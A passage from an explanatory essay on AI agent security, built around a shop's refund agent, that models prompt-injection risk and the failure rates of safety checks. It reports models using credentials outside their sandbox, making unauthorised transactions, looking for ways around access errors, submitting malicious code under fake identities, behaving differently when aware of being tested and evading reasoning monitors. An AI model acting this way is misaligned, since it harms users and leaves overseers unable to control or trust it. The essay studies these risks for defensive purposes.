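The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the risk for 100 or more, probably because the attack's success rate varies by situation. An average of 4.7% can combine tasks in which the attack often works with others in which it almost never does, and repetition adds little in the second group. In a constrained coding environment, for example, all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed.

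This makes the shop safer than the formula suggests only in some respects. An attacker who finds an email that works can send it again, to this shop and to every other shop with a similar agent. Successes may therefore be rarer than predicted at first and then come in large numbers. An attacker who learns from each failure also raises p.

Multiplying an average p by an average q is also a problem, because the attacks that fool the model tend to be the ones that get past the shop's checks. Mellafe Zuvic found that models were far more likely to follow an injection presented as part of the user's task than a crude one. Such an injection also looks more like ordinary work, so a detector or a clerk is more likely to miss it.

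Suppose half of the 1,000 emails are crude attacks, which the model always ignores and the checks would always catch. The other half are subtle, with p = 0.002 and q = 0.2. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.1, but the chance of at least one success is about 18% instead of 9.5%. Two checks of the same type can also fail on the same emails. A second language model may miss the same attack as the first, but an email's wording doesn't affect a comparison of account numbers.

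### Flaws that bypass the model

Some attacks don't depend on how likely the model is to follow an injected instruction. The attacks on Langflow servers and the flaws in LangGraph's saved-state filter didn't require a model to follow anything, so switching to a model that resists every injection would make a company no safer from them.

Semantic Kernel's search flaw is harder to classify, because the dangerous value did pass through the model. But p as the laboratories measure it may be the wrong number for this case. Their tests count an attack as successful when text in a document or web page redirects the agent to a harmful action. In the search flaw, the customer's message only had to make the model fill in a strange colour, which a model could do while processing the message as an ordinary request. Some of the benefit of training against injections would probably carry over to such cases,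 but none of the figures above measures how much.

Whether model alignment matters depends on the flaw. Alignment doesn't help against a missing login, may help when the attack has to go through the model's output, and can determine whether the attack succeeds when the only flaw is a missing check. In the shell-command experiment by Lazer and colleagues, the model's behaviour stopped the attack under three of the four frameworks.

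### What researchers have studied

System cards give p under many conditions, but hardly anyone publishes q for an ordinary application built on LangChain. Academic research seems similarly unbalanced. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) screened 743 records, kept 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025, and sorted the flaws by the part of the agent where each attack begins.

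| Part of the agent | Examples | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: what the model takes in | Prompt injection, jailbreaks | 56 (66%) |
| Reasoning | Hijacked goals, poisoned memory | 35 (41%) |
| Interaction | Forged messages between agents | 24 (28%) |
| Action: what the agent does | Tool misuse, code injection, sandbox escape | 4 (4.7%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a paper could count in several rows. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1.

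A count of papers doesn't measure risk, so it can't establish Hossain and colleagues' claim that the distribution is out of line with real-world risk. They explain the skew by noting that anyone with access to a model can test a prompt injection, while testing an attack on tools or a sandbox requires building a complete agent.

The way the review sorts papers probably also widens the gap. A paper about an email that leads to an improper refund could count under perception, where the attack starts, although the harm comes from the tool call. The count of four papers under action is also doubtful, since the review's table of flaw types cites nine different studies there, but even nine would be few compared with 56. One reviewer coded most of the papers. A second reviewer independently coded 15 of them and agreed on 94% of the classifications, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the main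 result.

The review covers research databases but not the security advisories and company reports where the flaws in LangChain, LangGraph and Semantic Kernel became public. Its coverage also ends in December 2025, before most of the experiments on permissions and delegation appeared. It is decent evidence that academics had written far more about fooling models than about what happens once a model is fooled, but it provides no evidence about whether a better model or better code would prevent more harm.

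### When the model oversteps without an attacker

Resistance to injected text, which concerns whose instructions the model follows, is only one part of alignment. Alignment also includes staying within the limits of a legitimate task, reporting honestly and refusing to do harm, even when nobody is trying to trick the model.

A model that resists attackers well can still go outside its sandbox when no one is attacking it. On the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 within 15 attempts in 2.6% of cases, close to the best result in The Decoder's report. Yet in a test with no attacker, the same model used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios.

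That second figure comes from November 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new model did this in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, so the test comes close to measuring what an agent does when the code around it is insecure. The rate changed by a factor of more than twelve between two versions of one model.

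OpenAI reports a comparable improvement in office work. It tested models on tasks in email, messaging, sales and similar applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task had a safe solution. In half of the test, the model also received a confirmation policy, which is written instructions about when to stop and ask the user.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
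|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosed | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy was only text in the prompt, and no code enforced it. It still prevented most of Sol's unauthorized transactions, because training had made Sol inclined to follow such instructions. Astra avoided most unauthorized transactions without being told to.

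In the shop, a model might overstep when a customer is unhappy with a $40 refund and wants $60. `issue_refund` rejects the higher amount because it exceeds the price of the lamp. A model trying to satisfy her could then refund $20 on another of her orders, for a lamp that arrived in perfect condition. She placed both orders and both refunds are below the price, so every rule in the code allows the payment. OpenAI tested this sort of persistence by showing agents warnings such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, but 19% is still not a low rate.

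This also happens outside artificial tests. Several times in 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned tasks, most notably in the incident that affected Hugging Face. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct in a UK government evaluation severe, after the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub.

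Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, because they can often tell when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor cheema cites Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, in which reviewers with access to the model's internal states concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. If it behaved better, the 3.1% is too low as a guide to real use.

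### Low rates still need a barrier

A defender of the four premises can reasonably reply that, even after all these improvements, a 3% failure rate is low for a test designed to provoke failures but would be intolerable for a security control. Rates in ordinary use are much lower, but the failures still add up. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, Mythos 5.1 had overstepped in order to finish the user's task. The shop's agent needs about five completions per message, or 1,000 a day for 200 messages. At a rate of 0.01%, it would overstep about once every ten days, or 36 times a year. Most of these oversteps would be trivial, but the model wouldn't flag the serious ones.

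OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour, but it also runs misalignment monitoring on all tool-using work by Astra in its external deployment, which uses significant computing power. It warns that the absence of failures in a test doesn't establish that the model will respect every limit elsewhere. In one test, Sol attacked planted targets outside its assigned task in 55.4% of runs and Astra did so in none, but the test involved only two kinds of target in unusually hard hacking exercises.

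Some barriers weaken as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when testers told it to, which shows an ability rather than an inclination. Even so, q can also depend on the model if the check is another model reading the first one's reasoning.

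Human approval can also become less reliable as the model improves. A better model sends the clerk fewer bad refunds, so the clerk approves more good ones in a row. Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command less often after a long series of harmless prompts. The shop could therefore raise q without noticing when it lowers p.

Fixed rules don't deteriorate in this way. The ownership check compares the two account numbers in the same way on every refund, and it blocks a mismatch whether the model was tricked, exceeded its authority or made a mistake. But it can't stop the $20 refund on the undamaged lamp. The shop could add a rule for that case once somebody thought of it. Until then, whether the refund goes out depends on the model's training and on the clerk reviewing refunds that day.
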